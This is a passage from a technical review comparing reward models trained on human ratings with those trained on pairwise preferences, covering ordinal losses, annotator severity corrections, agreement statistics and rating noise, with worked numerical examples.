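In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, the better images could have come from the annotators' instructions as easily as from the use of ratings. The paper says the comparison "isolates the effect of the training paradigm", and both reward models did have the same architecture. Both datasets also drew images from the same pool of generators and concerned aesthetic quality and texture. But the prompts and the instructions differed. Annotators who rated single images scored each image's quality and its fidelity, which covered distortions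 and other artefacts. Those who compared pairs had to consider first whether each image matched the prompt, then distortions, then texture and finally aesthetic appeal.

The published evidence for the comparison is also limited to example images. The finished generator gained 78 Elo points in a public arena for image generation and 93 in one for editing, but these gains are measured from the generator before reinforcement learning, so they show the effect of the whole training pipeline, not the difference between ratings and pairs.

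Still, this is a harder test than agreement with held-out labels, because reinforcement learning pushes the image generator toward images that the reward model overrates. A difference in score scale can't easily explain the outcome. The training method subtracts the average score of the images generated for a prompt and divides by the standard deviation of those scores, so multiplying every score by ten would change nothing.

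### A distribution over nine quality levels, learned from pairs

The ordinal probabilistic reward model of Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), which they present in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, outputs a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. Its name suggests training on ratings, but the basic version learns from about 130,000 preference pairs. The model reads each response separately, and the probabilities come from its predictions for the digits 1 to 9 as the next piece of text. The loss is

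−log P(rating of the preferred response > rating of the other),

where the two ratings are independent draws from the model's distributions. A tie counts as a failure. To score a response, the researchers take the mean of its distribution.

This loss does not target the mean rating or any other summary of human ratings. Suppose a share η of annotators prefers the first of two responses. The expected loss is lowest when the first response's draw is higher with probability η and the two draws never tie. Many pairs of distributions meet this condition, and either response can have the higher mean. For η = 0.4, one solution gives the second response a 5 for certain and the first a 4 with probability 60% and a 9 with probability 40%. The first response then has a mean of 6, so it gets the higher score although most annotators prefer the second. The loss on a single pair therefore doesn't determine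 which response should score higher, though comparisons with other responses would narrow the range of solutions.

The distributions can also fit preferences that no Bradley–Terry scores can. For example, suppose the ratings of three responses are spread evenly over {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}, respectively. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. All three have a mean rating of 5, so their final scores tie.

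Replacing the new loss with the Bradley–Terry loss in a 32-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks. Scoring by the most probable rating instead of the mean lowered accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points, mainly because it produced so many ties.

A second version of the method does use ratings of single responses, on a three-point scale of bad, normal and good. These correspond to ratings of 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. The simplest way to use the labels is to maximise the probability that both draws fall in the right ranges and in the right order. If one response is good and the other bad, the order is automatically right, and the loss becomes

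−log P(first draw in 7–9) − log P(second draw in 1–3).

This is ordinary classification into three classes, which ignores their order and does not favor a 9 over a 7. Chen and colleagues therefore widen the permitted combinations of ratings, so that training again favors raising the better response's rating and lowering the worse one's.

The result was tested on 500 role-play questions with 5 to 10 responses each. The table gives the share of questions for which annotators had labelled the highest-scoring response good.

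| Method | Trained on role-play data | Trained on role-play and general data |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Bradley–Terry | 48.6% | 51.2% |
| Margin Bradley–Terry | 49.3% | 53.4% |
| Ordinal model, pairs only | 49.4% | 54.1% |
| Ordinal model with quality levels | 50.7% | 55.8% |

This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing best-of-N on human ratings. The methods rank in the same order in both columns, but with 500 questions each figure has a sampling error of about 2.2 points, so most of the differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance. Any good response counts as a success, so the test cannot show whether a model found the best of several good ones. Even the best model chose a response labelled bad for 41% of the questions, although some questions may not have had a good response.

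The quality levels helped less on general benchmarks. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they raised accuracy from 66.1% to 67.3% on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of questions with checkable answers, but lowered it from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench. The researchers suspect the labels are the cause, since an AI model assigned most of the general labels and people made only simple corrections.

### Ranking one trajectory from each class

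*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses simulated robots instead of text. A person watches a trajectory, a record of a robot's states and actions, and rates it on a scale such as bad, neutral and good. The reward model scores each step, and the discounted sum of these scores is the trajectory's predicted return.

Their method, Ranked Return Regression for RL or R4, draws one trajectory from each of the n rating classes, numbered 0 to n − 1. It ranks them by predicted return, also from 0 to n − 1, and computes

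loss = the average of (rank − class)² over the n trajectories.

If trajectories from classes 1, 2 and 0 get ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3. True ranks change only in jumps, so training uses soft ranks, a smooth approximation with a usable gradient.

The formal guarantee assumes that the rater has a fixed reward function, that each class covers a range of true returns with no labelling errors, and that the model can represent the rater's function. It also assumes exact ranks, though a second theorem allows small errors in them. Under these assumptions, the loss is minimized by exactly those reward functions that place every trajectory above all those in lower classes. Kharyal and colleagues call this set of solutions complete, because it includes every function that fits the ratings, and minimal, because it includes no others. The loss in an earlier rating-based method pulls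 all the returns in a class towards the same midpoint, so it can exclude the true reward function.

The guarantee doesn't cover the order within a class. If five of 16 candidates belong in the top class, a reward function that ranks those five in reverse order is still a perfect solution. The guarantee also assumes error-free labels, and that assumption fails when two people give the same trajectory different ratings.

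We can work out what the loss targets in that case. With exact ranks, it equals 2/n times the sum, over all wrongly ordered pairs in the draw, of the difference between their classes. Let q_k(x) be the share of raters who give trajectory x the rating k, divided by the share of all ratings in the dataset that are k. The division is necessary because every class supplies one trajectory per draw, however rare it is. Ranking x above x′ gives a lower expected loss than the reverse if

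the sum over j and k of (k − j) q_k(x) q_j(x′) > 0.

This holds exactly when x has the larger value of (sum of k q_k)/(sum of q_k), which is a weighted mean rating. So R4 ideally ranks by mean rating if all classes are equally common, and otherwise gives extra weight to rare ratings. Suppose half of all ratings are 1s and only 5% are 5s. If 60% of raters give a trajectory a 5 and 40% give it a 1, its weighted mean is 4.75, although its ordinary mean is 3.4. It therefore ranks above a trajectory that everyone rates 4. A developer could correct for this by weighting the classes.

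In simulations with equally common classes, robots trained on R4's rewards learned faster or performed better than those trained with the earlier method on all three tasks. When the ratings arrived during training, R4 reached significantly higher returns than all four comparison methods on four of six tasks. R4 also beat the earlier method in a study with eight people, who each gave 100 ratings per task on one or two tasks, although some participants had put only a single trajectory in a class.

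These experiments test the behaviour that a reward model produces, which is a more demanding test than checking agreement with held-out labels. However, they measured success by the simulator's built-in reward, even in the human study, where people often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar built-in rewards. A robot could therefore score well without doing what its rater liked best. The comparisons also did not include least squares or an all-threshold loss.

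### An all-threshold loss on single responses

WildReward is the experiment closest to the theory. Peng and colleagues trained it by minimising the all-threshold logistic loss on labels for single responses. Afsharrad and colleagues applied the same loss to graded comparisons. WildReward's ideal score is the mean label on its four-level scale, whether the thresholds are free or shared. The table compares the larger, eight-billion-parameter version of WildReward with three existing reward models.

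| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench, hard pairs | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildReward, 8B | 86.0 | 69.7 | 65.6 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 90.4 | 55.8 | 60.6 |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | 93.1 | 49.3 | 62.5 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 95.1 | 54.0 | 64.4 |

WildReward is well behind on RewardBench but ahead on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more attractive style. It also leads on PPE Correctness, which uses a best-of-N setting, although the best response there is a correct one, not necessarily the one people rate highest.

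Peng and colleagues also used the scores to choose training data for a language model. They sampled eight of its responses to each prompt, then trained it with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 with WildReward's scores and to 60.4 with ArmoRM's. This is good evidence that the scores are useful for selection but weak evidence about the loss, because the reward models also differ in their training data and base models.

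One ablation shows that accuracy depends heavily on whose ratings the model learns to predict. Some users had reacted angrily when an assistant rightly refused a harmful request, and the researchers corrected 572 such labels out of 186,000. Without the corrections, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on pairs where refusing is right and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on pairs where answering is right. The model trained on uncorrected labels may have estimated the mean reaction quite well, but because users disliked refusals, the best-rated response was the wrong one when refusing was right.

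Peng and colleagues do not report a model trained on the same labels with a different loss. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a model with an all-threshold loss on annotators' own ratings of single responses and compares it with least squares or ordered logit. Least squares would probably perform similarly, since it also ranks responses by mean rating. The main difference is that the all-threshold model's predicted mean is an S-shaped function of its score.

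Ordered logit would be a more revealing comparison, since it can favour divisive responses. Detecting this would require several responses per prompt and enough ratings of each to tell which has the highest mean. Each WildReward label comes from one user's reaction, and HelpSteer2 has three to five ratings per response but only two responses per prompt.

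## How annotators use rating scales, and which guarantees survive it

All the guarantees so far concern the ratings that people would give. If a response's mean rating would be 4.2, a model trained with the right loss and enough data predicts a mean of 4.2, whether or not the response deserves it. Ranking responses by their mean ratings also ranks them by quality only under some assumptions about who rates which response and how they use the scale.

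### Fifteen experts rate and compare the same paintings

The best-controlled measurements come from *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 15 specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 paintings. Each of three categories had 50 paintings and its own panel of five specialists. The specialists began by studying reference paintings that illustrated each level of a 1-to-5 scale, and they could look at these again at any time. They then rated every painting in their category on five aspects, such as composition and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs of paintings on the same aspects and could declare a tie.

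The annotators still used the scale very differently. Their mean ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme ratings (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Each panel saw only its own category of paintings, so differences between the paintings could explain some of the gap in means, but every category included good, medium and poor paintings.

| Agreement between experts | Comparisons | Ratings |
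|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Fleiss' kappa on the same pairs | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| Pairs on which all five agree | 42.4% | 28.7% |

Kendall's W is 1 when all the experts rank the paintings identically and close to 0 when their rankings are unrelated. Fleiss' kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance. For the last two rows, the researchers converted each expert's ratings into wins, losses and ties.

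The comparisons were more consistent than the ratings, but they took about 108 hours in total, while the ratings took only 7. The ranking from one expert's comparisons correlated at 0.86 with the whole panel's ranking, compared with 0.79 when the expert used ratings.

Comparisons can produce less agreement than judging items one at a time. In a test for *SoliReward*, five annotators agreed more when marking single videos as pass or fail (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.49) than when comparing two videos (0.35). The difficulty of the pairs probably explains much of the difference between the studies, since two videos made from the same prompt can be almost equally good.

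Annotators also use rating scales differently outside art. The annotators for *SHOE* (2026) used a scale from 0 to 4 to rate the similarity of human actions in images. One gave more 0s than the others, another gave more 4s, and two mostly stayed near the middle. They agreed well on items at the ends of the scale and less well on those in between.

### The low agreement reported for VideoScore

*SoliReward* cites a kappa below 0.1 in an earlier dataset as evidence against rating scales. The figure comes from *VideoScore* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), in which raters scored generated videos as bad, average or good on five aspects. The first of two trials before the main annotation used 30 videos, and kappa was between 0.27 and 0.49 on every aspect. The table shows the second trial, which used 100 videos.

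| Aspect | Matching scores | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 78.7% | 0.088 |
| Temporal consistency | 69.9% | 0.562 |
| Degree of motion | 91.3% | 0.565 |
| Match with the prompt | 57.0% | 0.125 |
| Factual consistency | 72.7% | −0.089 |

Kappa is below 0.1 on only two of the five aspects, and on both, most of the raters' scores matched. This happens when nearly all the videos get the same score. If 88% of all scores were "average", for instance, two raters assigning scores at random in those proportions would still agree about 78% of the time. The low kappa is still a bad sign, because it means the raters didn't agree on which videos deserved the rarer scores. But it is weak evidence against rating scales in general, especially since temporal consistency had a kappa of 0.56 on the same scale.

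Training annotators may matter more than the rating format. For *VideoScore2* (2025), 15 annotators practised on annotated examples before rating videos from 1 to 5, and their agreement (alpha) was between 0.78 and 0.92 in two trials of 30 videos each.

### Ratings and comparisons of language-model responses

The closest counterparts to the painting study for language-model responses ask people to compare two responses just after rating them. Annotators did this for HelpSteer2-Preference and for the evaluation of *Command A* (2025), a language model for businesses, where they scored each response from 1 to 5 and then stated a graded preference. Because the ratings come first, they can influence the preference.

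Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and pairwise comparisons independently for 500 pairs of responses. The verdict (first better, second better or tie) was the same in both formats for only 41% of the pairs. About 33% would match by chance, given the same proportions of wins and ties. Most mismatches involved a tie in one format but not the other. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same response 66% of the time.

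Bansal and colleagues had 13 people give the ratings and a different 13 make the comparisons, so ordinary disagreement between people accounts for part of this result, although Zhao and colleagues cite it as disagreement within the same annotators. Even when everyone was making comparisons, a fourth annotator matched the majority of three others only 63% of the time, counting half a match when only the annotator or only the majority called a tie.

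Bansal and colleagues also tested best-of-64 with two reward models, one trained on ratings by GPT-3.5 and one on its comparisons. They measured how often people preferred the chosen responses to those of a reference model. When people compared the responses directly, the win rate was 34% without selection, 39% with the ratings model and 45% with the comparisons model. When people instead rated each response on its own, the ratings model raised the win rate by about 5 points and the comparisons model by about 4. That last difference between the models is too small to mean much, but training on comparisons had a clear advantage only when the evaluators also made comparisons.

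Neither comparisons nor scores are very stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. The figure was 74% where they had first chosen "much better" and 59% where they had chosen "slightly better". *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) has 40 cases in which several people scored the same response to the same prompt on a 100-point scale, and their highest and lowest scores differed by 35 points on average.

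*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) found that one PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Of 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges, each pair scored by one person, 20% had scores that differed by at least 15 points.

Average ratings can be reliable even when individual ratings aren't. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people rated on a scale from 1 to 5 how well captions fitted images. Their individual ratings varied, but the average rating correlated at 0.93 with the reference scores. It differed from those scores by about half a point on average, an error that matters less for choosing a caption than for predicting its exact score.

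### Strict and lenient annotators who agree on quality

Even if all annotators would rank the responses in the same order, some may rate more strictly than others. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) describes each annotator by an unknown function that turns true quality into a rating. It assumes only that the function is increasing, so an annotator can be harsh, generous, or harsh about poor work and generous about good work.

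If annotators are assigned to responses at random, the expected rating of a response is the average of these functions at its quality. An average of increasing functions is increasing, so the better response has the higher mean. The share of raters who rate it above each threshold is also at least as large as for the worse response, so its ratings stochastically dominate. All the losses compared earlier, including ordered logit and the exponential loss, therefore order the two correctly, apart from ties. Ties can arise because annotators with only five labels may give the same label to two responses of unequal quality.

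This reasoning is about averages over many annotators and helps little when each response has only one rating. Wang and Shah consider two items randomly assigned to two reviewers, one each. Suppose the lenient reviewer would score the better item 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, and the strict reviewer would score them 0.3 and 0.1. The lenient reviewer's item always gets the higher score, so picking the item with the higher score is right half the time. They prove that no deterministic rule beats a coin toss for every possible pair of reviewers.

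A randomised rule can do better, because the gap between the scores is larger when the lenient reviewer reviews the better item (0.9 against 0.1) than when the strict one does (0.7 against 0.3). Wang and Shah pick the higher-scoring item with probability (1 + w)/2, where w increases with the gap. With w = gap/(1 + gap), the rule is right 54% of the time in this example, and they prove that such a rule is always right more than half the time. The advantage is small, but it shows that ratings from uncalibrated people can contain information beyond each person's ranking, contrary to a common belief. A reward model is in a better position because it can pool ratings of many similar responses by many people.

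### When the strict annotator gets the better response

The order of the means can reverse if the assignment of annotators depends on the response. The strictest and most lenient painting experts differed by 1.35 points, and a gap that large is enough to rank a good response rated by a strict annotator below one that is a full point worse but rated by a lenient annotator.

Best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt, so assigning annotators non-randomly can be harmless. If doctors rate all the answers to medical questions and are stricter than everyone else, every candidate for a medical prompt is marked down in the same way, and the order within the prompt stays the same. The risk is greater when a developer sends different language models' outputs to different teams, or has a new team rate a new model's responses. A developer who rejects all candidates below a fixed score also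 needs ratings that are comparable across prompts.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, looked for rater effects in 6,312 ratings of news summaries. Fifteen people had scored summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models, on four seven-point scales. The model T5 had the highest average rating. After correcting for each rater's severity and use of the scale, they found that two models trained with human feedback ranked above it. One rater who had scored the new leader's summaries was unusually strict and tended to use the middle of the scale.

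Their correction uses the many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool for exam marking. For a single rating scale, it assumes that

log(P(rating k)/P(rating k − 1)) = quality − severity of annotator j − threshold k of annotator j.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) applies a model of this family to hate-speech labels, where a severe rater needs a more hateful comment before choosing the higher category. Separate thresholds for each annotator also capture whether the annotator gives mostly middle ratings (thresholds far apart) or mostly extreme ones (thresholds close together).

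A reward model can include annotator-specific thresholds too. It learns one score g from the text and a set of thresholds θ_jk for each annotator j, and the developer uses only g to choose between responses. With the all-threshold logistic loss, the mean-rating identity then becomes

the average of m_j(g) over the response's annotators = the response's average rating,

where m_j(g) = 1 + the sum over k of σ(g − θ_jk) is the rating the model expects from annotator j. The many-facet Rasch model satisfies the same identity with its own formula for m_j(g), because the slope of its log-likelihood with respect to quality is the rating minus the expected rating.

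Suppose typical thresholds are −3, −1, 1 and 3, a strict annotator's are all 1.5 higher, and a lenient annotator's are all 1.5 lower. For a response with a score of 0, the strict annotator's expected rating is 2.28 and the lenient annotator's is 3.72, about as far apart as the extremes among the painting experts. If the strict annotator gives one response a 3 and the lenient annotator gives another a 4, the scores that satisfy the identity are 1.5 and 0.62, so the correction ranks the response with the lower rating first.

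The correction works only if the data can separate severity from quality. If the strict annotator rated only one model's responses and the lenient annotator rated only another's, raising a model's scores and its annotator's thresholds by the same amount would leave every prediction unchanged. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish therefore recommend three to five ratings per response and overlapping annotator assignments.

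Their own analysis may not fully meet this need, because they fitted the model separately to each source of summaries. Each fit can measure a rater's severity only relative to the other people who rated that source. They could not estimate a version that covered all the sources at once. They present the result as a proof of concept, and the new ranking is best read that way.

Severity also has to stay the same across responses. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that this is often unrealistic, because an annotator can be harsh on only some subjects. It adds that most models also ignore the order of the ratings. With few ratings per annotator, the estimated thresholds may add more error than they remove. Wang and Shah quote the programme chair of a 2012 machine-learning conference, who had tried to normalise reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly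 harmful".

### Annotators who disagree and use different parts of the scale

Now suppose the annotators disagree about which response is better. A quarter rate response H a 5 and response J a 1, while the other three quarters rate H a 3 and J a 4. Every annotator rates both responses, so the result doesn't depend on who is assigned to which response. The scores in the last two rows assume thresholds of −3, −1, 1 and 3.

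| | H | J | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 3.5 | 3.25 | H |
| Median rating | 3 | 4 | J |
| Top-rating share | 25% | 0% | H |
| Share of annotators who prefer it | 25% | 75% | J |
| All-threshold logistic score | 1.04 | 0.52 | H |
| Ordered logit score | 0.78 | 1.15 | J |

The consistency results all hold here. The all-threshold logistic loss correctly ranks the responses by mean rating, which puts H first, while a loss trained on pairwise preferences would correctly rank J first. The rankings differ because the mean weights each annotator by the gap between their two ratings. The quarter of annotators who prefer H have a gap of four points, so they outweigh the rest, who prefer J by one point.

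Whether that is fair depends on why the gap is so wide. The minority may care a great deal, perhaps because J contains a mistake that only they noticed. Or they may mostly give 1s and 5s, like the painting expert with 81% extreme ratings. If they rated H a 4 and J a 2 instead, their preference would be the same, but the means would be 3.25 and 3.5, and J would win. We cannot tell which explanation is right from two ratings per person, but their ratings of other responses can help.

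Annotator-specific thresholds describe how each person uses the scale, but they don't change this outcome. When the same people rate both responses, the left-hand side of the identity is the same increasing function of g for H and J, so the response with the higher average rating still gets the higher score. The thresholds correct for who rated a response but don't adjust how much weight each annotator's gap has.

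Dividing each person's ratings by their usual spread changes the weights. If the minority's ratings typically vary twice as much as everyone else's, their gap of four counts as only two, and J wins. But this also removes differences in how strongly people feel. *Rating the Raters* explains that the Rasch tradition treats poor fit as information about the raters or the quality being measured, not as a reason to adjust the model. Raters who order H and J in opposite ways produce a poor fit because no single quality score can describe both groups.

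Annotators often disagree in this way on open-ended requests. In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), 25 people judged each of 1,250 items, which were either single responses to rate or pairs to compare. Reward models matched the human ratings less well on responses that divided the annotators, even when overall quality was similar. With 25 ratings, the standard error of a response's mean is a fifth of the standard deviation of its individual ratings. Data this dense could show how often the top-rated response changes depending on whether ratings are combined by mean, median or majority, which is hard to tell from three to five ratings per response.

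### Ratings replaced at random

Some annotators click without reading. Suppose that a share ε of all ratings, the same for every response, is replaced by a number drawn uniformly from 1 to 5. The mean then becomes

(1 − ε) × original mean + 3ε.

As with the random grades in Afsharrad and colleagues' tests, the averages move towards the middle of the scale but keep their order, so the logistic and squared all-threshold losses still rank the responses correctly. The top-rating shares also keep their order, because each changes by the same linear formula.

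The ranking by median has no such guarantee. If 60% of raters give response A a 4 and 40% give it a 5, its median is 4. If 45% give response B a 1 and 55% give it a 5, its median is 5. When uniformly random ratings replace 20% of the originals, the share of B's ratings at or below 4 becomes 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.52, and the share at or below 3 becomes 0.48. B's median therefore drops to 4, which ties it with A, whose median doesn't change. If B's original split had been 49% to 51%, its median would have fallen to 3, reversing the order. A model trained on these ratings with a loss that is consistent for absolute error would learn the new medians.

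The guarantee survives this noise in the limit of unlimited ratings, but the noise still increases the number of ratings needed in practice. Replacing 20% of the ratings shrinks the difference between any two means to 80% of its original size. Even if the spread of the ratings stayed the same, a developer would need about 1.6 times as many ratings to tell two responses apart as reliably.

In a dataset where 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, those who contradicted themselves more often gave scores 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is not symmetric noise, but random replacement may also explain part of the gap. Random answers average 50, so they lower the average whenever the prompts are mostly harmful. For instance, if the true average is 80, someone who answers at random 30% of the time averages 71.

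Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. These changes matter to a developer who uses a fixed cut-off for harm, but a uniform shift of ratings towards the middle could produce them without changing the order of any two prompts.

### Errors that depend on the response

The formula for the mean requires the same ε for every response. Suppose annotators have no bias against length but tire when reading long responses, so that 10% of ratings are random for a short response and 60% for a long one. If the short response has a true mean of 4.0 and the long one has a true mean of 4.5, their observed means are 3.9 and 3.6, and the worse response ranks first.

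An actual bias has the same effect more directly. If every annotator adds half a point for length, a long response that deserves 3.8 gets 4.3 and beats a short one that deserves 4.2. The bias can even make the long response more likely than the short one to be rated above each threshold, in which case every loss leads to the wrong order. More ratings only increase the model's confidence in that order. As with graded comparisons, thresholds cannot correct such a bias, even if each annotator has their own. The angry reactions to justified refusals in WildReward's data were an error of this kind.

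Researchers have to measure the size of such effects separately for each dataset. Bansal and colleagues found no length bias in theirs. Responses that people rated from 2 to 7 averaged 45 to 50 words at every rating, and the winners and losers of comparisons both averaged 49.5 words. But responses were limited to 128 tokens, so we can learn little from this about answers that run to several pages.

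Ghafouri and colleagues found stronger signs that scores depend on wording. When one person scored two prompts that meant the same thing, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One annotator gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor a score of 100 and a rephrased version a 0. Averaging across annotators largely cancels these errors if people react to wording in opposite directions, but the average is wrong if most react in the same direction.

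A developer could let the thresholds depend on length, so that a long response must be better than a short one to get the same score. But the developer cannot tell from ratings alone whether long responses do well because annotators are biased or because the extra text is useful. Finding out requires changing the text, for example by having annotators rate the same response with and without padding. Bansal and colleagues describe an earlier test of AI judges that added a paraphrased copy of a list to an answer, which made it longer without adding information.
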